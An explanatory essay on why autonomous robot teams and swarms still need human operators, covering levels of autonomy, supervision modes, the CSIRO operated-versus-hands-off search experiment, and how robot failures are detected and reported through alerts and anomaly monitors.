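# Why autonomous robot teams still need human operators

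## What does a human operator do in an autonomous robot team?

A robot team is a group of robots that work on one mission, each with its own tasks and some way of coordinating with the others. Such a team can explore and map a place that no person has entered, and look for survivors there, while onboard software decides most of the robots' movements. The robots' autonomy is this software, which senses, decides and acts without a person's input. Yet nearly all robot teams still have an operator, a person who watches, advises or directs them during the mission. What the operator can usefully do depends first on how the robots are organised.

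### Swarms, teams and fleets

Each robot in a swarm follows simple rules about its neighbours and immediate surroundings. The group's behaviour comes from these local interactions, not from a plan held by any robot. The classic rules come from computer graphics, where Craig Reynolds used them to animate flocks of birds: each bird avoids hitting its neighbours, matches their velocity and stays near the middle of them. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of how people work with such systems, describes a real swarm of 112 robots. Its operator sent new software to one "gateway" robot, which broadcast it to the rest, and the operator read the swarm's state through the same robot. Swarms tolerate the loss of members and grow easily, though a single robot would probably achieve nothing useful alone. In 2015, most swarms were still confined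 to the laboratory or the simulator.

A robot team in the narrower sense has explicit goals and plans, and its members can differ in their abilities. The Australian research agency CSIRO led one in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA had robots search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) explains that CSIRO's robots bid for tasks, and the robot in the best position and with the right equipment took the job. The robots also shared map data, so any of them could explore a side passage that another had skipped. The team tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-break.

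A fleet is an even looser group, in which many robots do separate jobs under one organisation. Waymo's driverless taxis are a fleet, since each car carries its own passengers and no trip depends on another car's. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical warehouse to show where coordination begins. If each robot picks a package at random, they all serve the same goal, but two may set off for the same package. If each robot broadcasts which package it intends to fetch, the robots are coordinating, because one robot's choice constrains the others'. Packages too heavy for one robot require more than this, because the robots must plan to lift them together.

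Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) use "swarm" differently in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, applying it to any three or more unmanned platforms that share a mission and a unified command. Their definition would include the CSIRO team. The distinction between a team and a swarm matters to an operator because a team has a plan that a person can read and change, while the operator of a swarm has to influence the local rules, or the robots that follow them, and wait to see what the whole swarm does.

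### From the joystick to full autonomy

Suppose four robots, two on tracks and two on legs, are searching an earthquake-damaged building while one operator sits in a van outside. CSIRO's system offered its operator four ways to run a team like this.

The most hands-on form of control is teleoperation, in which the operator steers one robot remotely using its camera and gives the other three little attention meanwhile. With waypoint navigation, the operator marks a point on the map and the robot works out how to reach it. In directed autonomy, the robots divide up and carry out the work themselves, while the operator adds tasks or changes priorities. CSIRO's operators could raise the priority of a region of the map, or of every path that crossed a region. Prioritizing paths is useful when nobody knows how far an area extends, because the operator can mark a doorway to raise the priority of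 whatever lies behind it. Under full autonomy, the robots choose all their tasks without the operator's direction.

Robinson and colleagues recorded how two expert operators divided their time among these modes in six half-hour missions on an outdoor course. The operators, who could intervene whenever they liked, spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy and 12% in full autonomy. Teleoperation never took more than about three minutes of a run. Both operators had about a hundred hours of practice on the system, so a novice might well teleoperate more often. In another experiment, reviewed by Kolling and colleagues, operators could let a swarm spread out by itself or send parts of it to chosen waypoints, and they did best when they mixed the two.

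### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers use the term supervisory control for arrangements between joystick control and full autonomy. The operator sets goals, watches progress and intervenes occasionally, and the machine works on its own the rest of the time. An operator might teach a remote arm to unscrew a nut, store the routine, start it with one button and take over again only if the nut jams. This changes the operator's work. The National Research Council observed in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) that automation had produced more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

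To describe how far a machine has taken over, researchers still use a scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. The original table was long, and the version that most people cite condenses it to ten steps:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
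| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

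The step from level 6 to level 7 matters most for an operator, because from level 7 up the machine acts without giving the operator a chance to object first. Kolling and colleagues place human-swarm systems at level 7 or higher. A swarm operator therefore mostly learns of the robots' actions after the fact and corrects the next one.

A single number for a whole system, however, hides how much automation varies between its tasks. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. One system can sit at a different level for each. The CSIRO team's robots chose where to explore without asking anybody, which is high on the scale. But their object detectors raised many false alarms, and the competition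 capped the number of reports a team could submit (45 reports for 40 hidden objects in the final). The operator therefore reviewed every detection before it went to the scoring server, which is something like level 5. Even in the experimental runs that Robinson and colleagues label fully autonomous, the operator, who could not steer the robots, still had to confirm what they had found. "Full autonomy" in robotics papers often means autonomy of movement, so it helps to check what the people in the study were still doing.

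### In the loop and on the loop

A cruder distinction has become more common in policy and military writing. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center define a function as "human in the loop" if it cannot proceed without a person's decision. With a "human on the loop", it can proceed by itself, but a person supervises it and can change what it does.

They divide on-the-loop supervision further by when the person's input takes effect. In synchronous supervision, the operator watches continuously and intervenes in real time, as when the operator in the van stops a robot heading for a weak floor. In asynchronous supervision, the operator reviews the work periodically, say after each sweep of a storey, and the corrections apply to the next sweep. In anticipatory supervision, the operator sets limits before the robots decide anything, for example by closing off the unsafe staircase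 on the map so that the robots plan around it.

Most missions need more than one of these roles. Barca (2026) points out in *A review of human swarm interaction* that operators may have to switch between supervising from outside and taking part in low-level decisions. The operator in the van could be on the loop for exploration and in the loop for every image that might show a survivor. Barca reports that a single person has supervised 174 ground and air vehicles at once, which is too many for anyone to approve each movement.

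Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich go further and argue that keeping a person in the loop is virtually impossible in a decentralised swarm, and that real-time supervision is poorly suited to one, because there is no central point from which to understand or redirect the whole swarm. Their conclusion looks too strong, and their comparison rests on qualitative ratings from the literature, not on measurements. Kolling and colleagues describe several experiments, most of them in simulation, in which a person steered a swarm in real time, for instance by driving one "leader" robot whose movements influenced its neighbours. That person had real control over the swarm, though it was less precise than the control a task list gives the operator of a team.

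### Three reasons for having an operator

Kolling and colleagues expected swarms to run mostly autonomously, but thought an operator could be beneficial and even necessary for three reasons, which later writers have mostly repeated. A person can recognise the autonomy's shortcomings and make up for them. A person may have "out-of-band" information, which bears on the mission but is missing from the robots' sensors and data. A person can also convey a change of intent, meaning a change in what the people responsible want the mission to achieve and within what limits.

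The survey gives this list in one sentence of its introduction, as a reason for studying the subject. It cites no experiment to support the list, and notes immediately afterwards that few studies of supervisory control of swarms existed. The list is a sensible way to sort what operators do, but it doesn't show whether they do it well or how much a mission gains from it.

Others have lengthened the list. Kolling's later lecture slides, *Human-Swarm Interaction*, repeat the three roles and add a fourth, "Debug", without elaborating. Debugging plausibly differs from the first role in its aim. An operator who frees a trapped robot is rescuing the mission, whereas one who debugs wants to know why the software drove the robot into the trap, perhaps so that the next mission goes better. Barca restates all three reasons and adds two more. One is high-level reasoning in unstructured surroundings,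 which overlaps with the first reason. The other is responsibility for decisions when the robots undertake high-risk tasks, which has more to do with who answers for the outcome than with any skill the robots lack.

All three of the original reasons for having an operator come up in the damaged building. Twenty minutes into the search, one of the tracked robots reaches a gap between a fallen beam and a wall, and its software classifies the gap as passable. The robot drives in, snags, backs out and tries again, while its status line still reads "exploring". This is a silent failure, one that the robot does not detect and so does not report. The operator notices that one corner of the map has stopped growing, backs the robot out by hand and assigns the passage to one of the legged robots. Handling such failures is the operator's first role. Something similar happened on the CSIRO course, where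 an added obstacle left a narrow passage. The robots running without an operator got stuck there, while in the matching run an operator intervened and the team got past.

Then a witness phones the van to say that two people ran down to the basement workshop when the shaking began. The robots are working properly this time, but they can't receive the call. They are searching the upper floors because nothing they have sensed favours the basement. The operator raises the priority of every path through the basement door, and the robots re-plan. The goal is still to find survivors, and the operator has only told the robots where to look.

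An hour later the crews have brought out everyone who was missing, but gas is leaking somewhere, and the incident commander won't let anyone enter until the robots have found the leak. Rooms that counted as finished now count as unfinished, because a camera search for people doesn't detect gas. A slow robot with a gas sensor is now more useful than a fast one without. The robots could not have learned from anything they observed inside the building that the commander's priorities had changed, so someone has to tell them.

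This third role differs from the second, although a new goal is also something the robots do not know. The commander's order changed what would count as doing the job, whereas the witness's call changed the best way to do it. Robots that can take in a new fact may still have no way to take in a new goal.

A single event can also call for two roles. Suppose the commander first learns of the gas when the same witness calls back to report a strong smell near the boiler room, and changes the mission in response. The operator must then pass on both the location, which is out-of-band information, and the new goal, which is intent. With only the location, the robots will look for survivors beside the boiler, and with only the new goal, they will check the whole building for gas and may reach the boiler room last. The trapped robot could also require two roles. If the witness mentioned that the floor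 beyond the gap had collapsed, the operator would be correcting a failure and also supplying the reason not to send a second robot after the first.

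## How much does a person add to a team that can already run alone?

The most direct test is to send the same robots over the same ground twice, once with an operator who can intervene and once without. Robinson and colleagues did this six times with the CSIRO robots, and the operator improved the team's results by a little over a tenth on average. But most of the extra finds came from one pair of runs, in which the robots stopped making progress and the rules kept the operator from helping.

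### Four hours in a cave

The experiment built on data from an earlier trial. When the cave round of the Subterranean Challenge was cancelled because of the pandemic, the CSIRO team staged its own version in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland, with four one-hour runs. Robots and operator together found 16 of a possible 44 objects. The operator drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours, to send them into parts of the cave that they weren't exploring.

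In those few minutes, the operator redirected the robots, which led to two extra detections, and identified two objects by inspecting the map. These may have been the same two objects, so the operator accounted for between two and four of the sixteen. Each of the four runs scored four points, including the one in which the robots moved least.

The robots always had an operator in the caves, so we can't tell from the logs what they would have scored alone. But the operator steered so little that the robots might not need one for steering at all. Robinson and colleagues designed a controlled experiment to test this.

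### Twelve matched runs

The new missions lasted half an hour each and took place outdoors at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. Fencing, barriers and barrels formed a different course on each of three days, with 16 objects on each course. Two operators each ran every course twice. In the first run, the operated run, the operator could intervene at will. In the second, the hands-off run, the operator started the robots and then only confirmed their detections. The operator wasn't allowed to intervene even if a robot got stuck or headed for ground that the operator knew it couldn't handle. Safety observers with an emergency stop followed the robots in both runs.

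These are the published totals and averages:

| | Operated | Hands-off |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Time to the first detection | 2:24 | 3:02 |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1:43 | 1:08 |
| Further wait before the operator's report scored | 1:41 | 0:31 |

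Teams with an operator covered 11% more ground and travelled 14% further than teams without one. (The paper reports slightly lower percentages, apparently because it divides the differences by the average of the two conditions.) Operators used the joystick for an average of only about two minutes per run.

Despite these gains, the operators rated the operated runs significantly higher for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort, and in those runs they were slower to deal with what the robots found. In mission 1, an operated run, a robot detected the mannequin survivor 43 seconds after the start. The operator first looked at the detection almost eleven minutes into the run, and the report scored at 13:50. In the matching hands-off run, the robots needed more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, but the report scored at 7:44, so the alarm for a real casualty would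 have been raised about six minutes sooner.

That comparison is a little unfair to the operators. Robinson and colleagues point out that fast reporting was not part of how the team worked, and a late report earned as many points as an early one. In the hands-off run, the operator had also already seen the objects on the same course. Still, some of the delay is to be expected when one person both directs the robots and checks their pictures.

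### Where the extra objects came from

The mission tables make it possible to compare the runs pair by pair. This count includes only objects that the team found and reported within the half hour:

| Missions | Course | Operated | Hands-off | Last counted detection, operated | Last counted detection, hands-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 18:30 | 27:17 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 17:34 | 13:23 |
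| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 20:31 | 25:02 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 29:31 | 26:59 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 | 24:24 | 24:42 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 29:23 | 25:34 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 | | |

The hands-off total is 79, not the published 81. The two disputed objects are from mission 8, where one robot detected a rope at 29:29 but the operator reviewed it only after time had run out, and another robot detected a helmet at 30:44. Robinson and colleagues state that neither object scored, but the total reaches 81 only if both are included. A total of 80 is also defensible, because the robot detected the rope in time, and in mission 11 the operated team gets credit for a helmet detected at 29:23 with no review recorded in the table. The operator's advantage is 11 objects under the stated rule and 9 under the published total. If both late finds count, the hands-off team also wins the fourth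 pair by 16 to 14.

Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 objects. The two runs were level for the first twelve minutes, and at 12:21 the operated team had detected seven objects and the hands-off team six. After that the operated team found seven more and the hands-off team found one. The hands-off robots had got stuck at the narrow passage. According to the operator, who could only watch, one robot got through a tight spot, but the software then generated no task on the far side, so it didn't continue. He thought driving it a little way past a chair or setting a couple of waypoints would have got it going again. Later in the run another robot pulled at some temporary fencing, and a safety observer stopped it.

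The other operator's hands-off team ran the same course in mission 8 and found twice as many objects, so the layout alone doesn't explain the failure. Since the software could handle that course on one run and fail on another, one good autonomous run is weak evidence that the next will go well.

In missions 3 and 4, the hands-off team was ahead at first. After 13 minutes and 23 seconds, it had found 13 objects and the operated team had found 11. The hands-off team found nothing in the remaining sixteen minutes, while the operated team went on to find all 16. As in missions 5 and 6, the robots did well without an operator until they ran out of productive things to do, at which point a person could still see where to send them. The loss was smaller in missions 3 and 4.

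Elsewhere the operator made little difference to the number of objects found. In mission 2 the hands-off team found as many as the operated team, even though one of its robots got caught on equipment and another fell over, but it detected its last object almost nine minutes later. On course 3 one operator's team found one more object than the hands-off team, and the other's found the same number but took longer. Excluding missions 5 and 6, the operated teams found 76 of 80 objects and the hands-off teams found 72.

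The operators missed objects too. Across the six pairs of runs, 13 objects were found only in the operated run, two only in the hands-off run, and four in neither.

### How far to trust the comparison

Of only six pairs, three favoured the operated team and three were ties. If steering made no difference, three untied pairs would still all favour the same side one time in four. Robinson and colleagues report statistical significance for the workload ratings but not for the scores. The result is consistent with a real benefit, and what happened in missions 5 and 6 makes one easy to believe, but its size is very uncertain.

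The safety result is weaker still. In the hands-off runs, one robot got caught on equipment, one fell and one pulled at the fencing. In the operated runs, an observer stopped a robot on a steep ramp before it could fall, and another robot fell into a ditch. Robinson and colleagues report a 34% lower rate of safety events per minute of robot time in the operated runs, but that figure rests on only five events. If one of the hands-off events had happened in an operated run instead, the order would have reversed.

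The order of the runs was the same in every pair, so anything that changed between the first and second run, such as the light or the state of the robots, could have influenced the comparison. The operator also knew the course and the objects by the second run. Since he couldn't steer in that run, this knowledge probably sped up his reviews more than it improved the score. If it did affect the score, it would have favoured the hands-off team.

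Both operators had spent at least two years with the system and belonged to the team that built and tested it. Robinson and colleagues say that less experienced staff could not have led these missions. The experiment therefore measures close to the most a person could add with this system, not what a firefighter with a day's training would add.

The site probably made the operators look more useful than they would be underground. CSIRO had built its autonomy for tunnels and caves, and one operator explained that outdoors the robots sometimes got stuck because they detected gigantic "frontiers", the edges between mapped and unmapped space, and treated them as areas to explore. Other choices hid some of an operator's value. The robots can carry small radio relays to extend contact with the base, but the software doesn't decide where to drop them, so in the competition the operator did. For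 the experiment, the team placed the relays beforehand. In a real cave, robots running without an operator wouldn't have had that help and would probably have lost contact with the base sooner.

The main caveat is that the hands-off runs still relied on a person to check every detection. The operator could correct a detection's label or position in operated runs but not in hands-off runs, even if the picture made the error obvious. In mission 1, an operator had to locate two objects on the map by hand, and he believed that at least one point would have been impossible without him. In mission 4, an operator thought he might have spotted a missed object in another camera frame. Some of the gap between operated and hands-off runs may therefore come from better reading of the pictures rather than better movement of the robots.

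So the experiment measures what steering and correction add when people already place the radios, start the robots, filter out the false alarms and stand by with an emergency stop. Because the system still needs all of that work, the gain of 11 objects in 96 estimates only part of the human contribution.

### What the swarm comparisons measured

The evidence from swarms is thinner. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues describe a study in which people supervised a swarm on patrol and in pursuit. They conclude, without giving a figure, that the operators had "some positive impact" on performance.

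They also cite a much-simplified search for radiation, but their account differs from the original experiment. In *Human Swarm Interaction for Radiation Source Search and Localization*, Bashyal and Venayagamoorthy (2008) simulated 20 robots in a building. Left alone, the robots moved in straight lines and turned at walls. Once a robot sensed radiation, it shared its position with its neighbours, which then moved towards the strongest reading. A user could take over one robot at a time, move it, and make it repel its neighbours or send them in a chosen direction.

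In a trial by Bashyal and Venayagamoorthy, five users operating a robot swarm completed the search in 314 seconds on average, while the swarm alone took 637. The mission ended when at least one robot had visited each of seven points, which were marked on the users' map but not available to the swarm. Kolling and colleagues report this as human-operated swarms being significantly better at finding radiation sources, but the comparison included no sources. Software that had the same seven points could have sent robots straight to them, so the trial mostly shows the value of having the locations in advance.

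The statistical evidence is also weak. Completion times varied widely, and a standard t-test on the published averages and spreads, with five runs in each group, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

The same users had first practised on a task that did contain a source, marked on their map. The swarm alone needed about 70 seconds to reach it. On their first attempt the users made the swarm slower, partly because they were trying out the controls, but after several attempts three of the five had beaten the unaided swarm's average time. When the robots already had a good method for the task, a beginner who knew where the source was could only just improve on it.

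### Why the average misleads

According to the tables, the CSIRO operators added 11 objects over six missions, or about 1.8 per mission, but three missions gained nothing and the others gained one, three and seven. The average combines a common case, in which the operator hardly affects the final count, with a rare case, in which a team without an operator misses half of the objects it could have found.

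A small trial can miss the main benefit of having an operator. Suppose a stall like the one in mission 6 happens in one hands-off run out of six, which is a guess from a single event. If the experiment were repeated, the chance that six hands-off runs would contain no such stall is (5/6)⁶, or about a third. Researchers might then reasonably conclude that the robots were fine by themselves.

Better software makes the operator's benefit harder to measure. If stalls became ten times rarer, at one run in 60, an operator would add only about 0.1 objects per mission on average from preventing them, even though each stall would still lose the team seven objects. Researchers could not distinguish that average from zero with six pairs of runs. They would have to run a great many missions or create the failures on purpose. The narrow passage on course 2 partly did this, but the average benefit then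 depends on how many such traps the designers chose to build.

Whether the average understates the operator's value depends on how serious a failure is. A warehouse can fetch a missed package tomorrow, so the average may be the right measure there. But when robots search for survivors, five thorough searches don't make up for a sixth that left half a building unexplored. The average can also hide the harm operators do, since their worst mistakes may be rare too. In one cave run, CSIRO's operators took over from the autonomy and rolled robots over.

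It also suggests that operators could do less in an ordinary mission and still provide most of the benefit. After watching the hands-off runs, one of the CSIRO operators concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". Mission 6 had such a reason, and according to his colleague the remedy was a short push or a couple of waypoints. An operator who follows this rule has to recognise the one run in which the robots need help, and do so in time to help them.

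## How does anyone notice that the autonomy is failing?

An operator can rescue a run only if some sign of the failure appears in time. A robot may report the failure itself, but often the evidence is on the map, in the combined movements of several robots, or in how the results compare with the mission's goal. It therefore helps to sort failures by who can detect them.

### Who can see the failure

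Failures are easiest to deal with when the robot reports them. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), volunteers supervised a Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, while it explored a test area. In some sessions the robot sent a "stuck" alert whenever it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. The volunteer could then place a waypoint to lead it out.

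A silent failure of one robot is much easier to miss. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems and let them step in once in each. In three of the tunnel systems, the robot ended up visibly stuck. In the other, it kept moving, but at a junction it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake, although they had just one robot to watch.

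Some failures happen at the group level, where no single robot can detect them. A swarm can split into two parts that both keep good formation. Robots can jam a doorway, or two of them can search the same room because neither has a record of the other's visit. Well-documented field cases are scarce. The nearest comes from a DARPA programme that tested very large groups of drones and ground vehicles at urban combat training sites. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with CCAST, another team's system in the same programme. Its robots could communicate only through a central access point, so two neighbours lost contact if either one's link dropped, which raised the risk of a collision. A robot might detect that its own link was down, but it had no information about where its neighbour was heading.

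One broken robot can cause a group to fail. *Bugs with Features* (2025) reports that one of the most severe failures in collective motion occurs when a robot stops permanently and its neighbours don't recognise it as faulty. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that failed robots can obstruct the rest if nobody can remove them. Both findings qualify the usual claim that swarms keep working when they lose members.

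Finally, robots can carry out the wrong task perfectly. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator of a simulated fleet reassign robots by hand, because the automatic assignment "may not match human intent". The researchers report no incident that prompted this feature. The closest real case is probably the CSIRO robots, which chased gigantic frontiers outdoors because they were following rules that suited a cave.

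A failure can move from one class to another when the software changes. The Spot robot also sent an alert if the area it had explored didn't grow for ten seconds. A similar rule would have detected the simulated robot's problem in its old tunnel, but it would also send an alert whenever a robot had a good reason to cross ground it had already explored.

### What the operator has to see

If the robots don't report a failure, the operator has to notice it. That takes situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A list of robots marked "active" supports only the first of these, and each class of failure needs different evidence:

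| Failure | What the robots report | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failure | An alarm | The alarm, with the robot's position and a recent picture |
| Silent failure of one robot | Nothing unusual | A map that has stopped growing, or a path that retraces old ground |
| Group failure | Nothing unusual from any robot | All the paths and radio links on one map, with places visited twice |
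| Wrong task | Good progress | Each robot's current task, set beside the purpose of the mission |

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a display of this kind for drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional miniature of the site, with colours marking which surfaces the drones have finished and which waypoints they have visited. A flat map shows the whole fleet, and a text board lists each drone's state and alerts. The selected drone appears in full detail and the others as simple markers. In an early version, the view zoomed in, turned and followed whichever drone the operator selected. Pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so the view moves more gently in the final version.

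Swarm operators may need surprisingly little detail. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a swarm through a foraging task with three amounts of data. They received the position of one robot at each time step, the swarm's centre and average heading (which the robots worked out among themselves), or the position of every robot. Operators did about as well with the centre and heading as with all the positions, and any difference was too small to detect statistically. In a related search and navigation task, the swarm's centre and the spread of its positions were also enough.

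These experiments tested how well people could steer a swarm, but a summary good enough for steering can hide a failure. Suppose 20 robots move 100 metres and one breaks down at the start. The centre of the swarm ends up only five metres short of where it should be. If the swarm splits and half the robots go 50 metres east while the other half go 50 metres west, the centre doesn't move. The spread would reveal the split, so a display meant for catching failures should include the spread and probably the number of robots still in contact.

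Operators also have to learn what normal behaviour looks like. In another study that Kolling and colleagues review, people had to choose which command, disperse or gather, would make a simulated swarm cover more ground. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first and 80% by the end of 50 trials, so people can learn to predict a swarm, though they still made mistakes after practice.

### When there is too much to watch

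Even a good display helps only if the operator pays attention to it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated search missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds and showed several drones, which explained their own decisions, such as flying lower because of mist. Some of the explanations were wrong. None of the viewers was flying the drones, so the study measures only how well people follow events.

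The workers' most common complaint was that things happened too fast. Of the 65 comments that the researchers sorted into themes, 22 were about this, and 19 of those came from missions in which two drones acted at once. One worker wrote that "the drones were all doing separate things and too quickly for me to understand". The experienced viewers made similar complaints.

When a single drone reacted correctly to real mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. With two events at once and a minute and a half to follow them, 64% of the workers followed both if the explanations were brief, and 48% if they were detailed. Checking the drones' reports also became harder. More than 80% of the workers looked at the video, or wanted to, when there was only one event, but only about a fifth looked at both videos when there were two events and one of the drones was mistaken.

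Experience didn't stop people from accepting a convincing error. In one mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it, and five of the seven experienced viewers believed a person was there. They did far better when a blinking icon showed that a drone needed manual control. Six of the seven noticed the fault and said they would have taken over.

Xu and colleagues found a similar limit with six professional pilots, who supervised up to 15 simulated drones and answered questions about the situation as they worked. The pilots maintained situation awareness with five to ten drones. With more than ten, they became reactive and focused mainly on exceptions, so they depended more on the system to flag problems.

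An operator cannot monitor a very large group by watching each robot, even if their attention never flags. In tests described by Taranta and colleagues, a single operator commanded 174 vehicles by giving orders to the swarm as a whole. Checking every vehicle in turn, for five seconds each, would have taken fourteen and a half minutes. A silent failure would have lasted about seven minutes, on average, before the operator looked at the failed vehicle.

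### How a robot can tell that it needs help

Most people in the simulated tunnels said they would rather have the robot ask for help than have to notice problems themselves, and novices felt this most strongly. To ask for help, a robot needs some way to detect that it is in trouble.

The simplest way to notice a failure is with a fixed rule, like the one that made Spot report being stuck. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) notes that swarms often rely on time-outs, which count a robot as failed if it doesn't answer a message within a set time. Time-outs detect dead robots and broken links, but not a robot that answers promptly while doing something useless.

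An anomaly monitor casts a wider net by learning what normal operation looks like and flagging departures from it. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, developed one for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. It works like this:

1. The researchers train a model only on runs that went well. From recent camera images, joint positions and motor commands, the model learns to predict what comes next.
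2. While the robot works, the monitor computes a score at each moment. One version measures the model's uncertainty about its prediction, and another measures how far the prediction was from what happened. Both tend to rise when the situation is unlike the good runs.
3. The monitor smooths the scores over 50 readings, so that one odd camera frame doesn't count for much, and keeps the highest value of the run.
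4. The researchers calculate the same value for good runs that they kept out of training, and set a threshold that only a small share of them, say 5%, would exceed.
5. If a new run exceeds the threshold, the monitor flags it.

The fourth step is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. It needs no examples of failure. Suppose the threshold is set from 100 good runs. If the next good run takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to land in any of 101 positions relative to theirs. A threshold at the 96th-lowest score leaves five positions above it, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 101, just under 5%. Moving the threshold up from the 95th score to the 96th is a small correction, but without it the chance would be 6 in 101, or nearly 6%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a related monitor whose threshold changes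 during a run, omits this correction and so treats its error rate as approximate.

Ward and colleagues report that their monitor had a 3.8% better failure detection rate than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters. They also warn that the promised false-alarm rate may not hold in service, because hardware wears, sensors drift and surroundings change. Later successful runs then no longer resemble those used to set the threshold.

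In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested calibrated failure detectors on a real robot arm amid clutter, unfamiliar objects and changed lighting. They measured each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over a range of thresholds. For one of the two control policies, an existing detector scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure scored 0.73. Adding deliberately disturbed runs to the detector's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With the other policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for calling every run a failure.

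The trivial rule scored so well because failures were common. A score of 0.73 implies that almost six in ten test runs failed. In a working fleet that rarely failed, the same rule would be useless.

Even a perfect anomaly monitor wouldn't show whether a person could help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a policy that takes this into account, using 134 simulated exploration runs. From the robot's recent movement and the map around it, the policy's neural network estimates how much progress the robot will make by itself, which is a form of self-assessment, and how much it will make after a person steps in. Training rewarded alerts that led to progress and penalised unanswered alerts when the robot made progress anyway. The trained policy sent alerts mostly when it predicted little progress from the robot alone, and more often when it predicted that a person would make a difference.

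Twenty people then supervised the real Spot for three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking pictures of objects that the robot had detected:

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, people explored 19% more ground than without alerts and found the work less demanding. But the study involved only one robot and mostly novices. An alert counted as useful if the person stepped in and the robot then made progress, so the robot might have freed itself in some of these cases. The researchers checked this in simulation by replaying 40 situations with and without help, and help added an average of 7.7 square metres.

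The wording of a robot's request for help also matters. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a method that picks the request most likely to lead the listener to the right repair. It prefers a more specific request when a short one would be ambiguous, so a robot might report a cable around its left track instead of just asking for help.

### Why most alerts can be false

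A monitor can perform well on each robot and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose each robot is in trouble for 1% of its working minutes, and a monitor checks every robot once a minute. It catches 95% of the troubled minutes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the good ones.

In an average minute, one robot out of 100 is in trouble. The monitor catches 95% of robots in trouble and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it raises an average of 0.95 true alerts and 4.95 false ones per minute. Only 16% of its alerts are real. Over an hour, the operator gets 354 alerts, of which 57 are real, and the monitor misses three minutes in which a robot is in trouble. At ten seconds per alert, checking them all would take the operator 59 minutes.

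As robots become more reliable, a smaller share of the alerts are real. If trouble occurred in only 0.1% of minutes and the monitor stayed the same, fewer than 2% of alerts would be real. At the original rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half the alerts to be real. Raising the alert threshold can achieve that, but the monitor will then miss more real trouble.

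The Spot alerts led to useful help much more than 16% of the time, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The robot was also often in difficulty, in an area with narrow passages and places where its navigation deadlocked. Even the learned policy sent about 1.07 alerts a minute. At that rate, 100 robots would send the operator 107 requests a minute.

The calculation simplifies by treating every minute as a separate event. Real faults last for a while, and one confusing corner can set off a string of false alarms, so software that groups repeated alerts would reduce the load. Dealing with an alert may also get quicker with practice, though the operator still has to resolve the false alarms. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025) describes a system in which a new kind of fault starts a long exchange with the operator, while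 a familiar one needs only a brief confirmation.

### What asking leaves out

A robot can request help only for trouble that its software detects, so silent failures go unreported. The three missed minutes an hour in the example are silent failures. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but also produce more false alerts, and it wouldn't help much with a failure that looks normal in the monitor's data.

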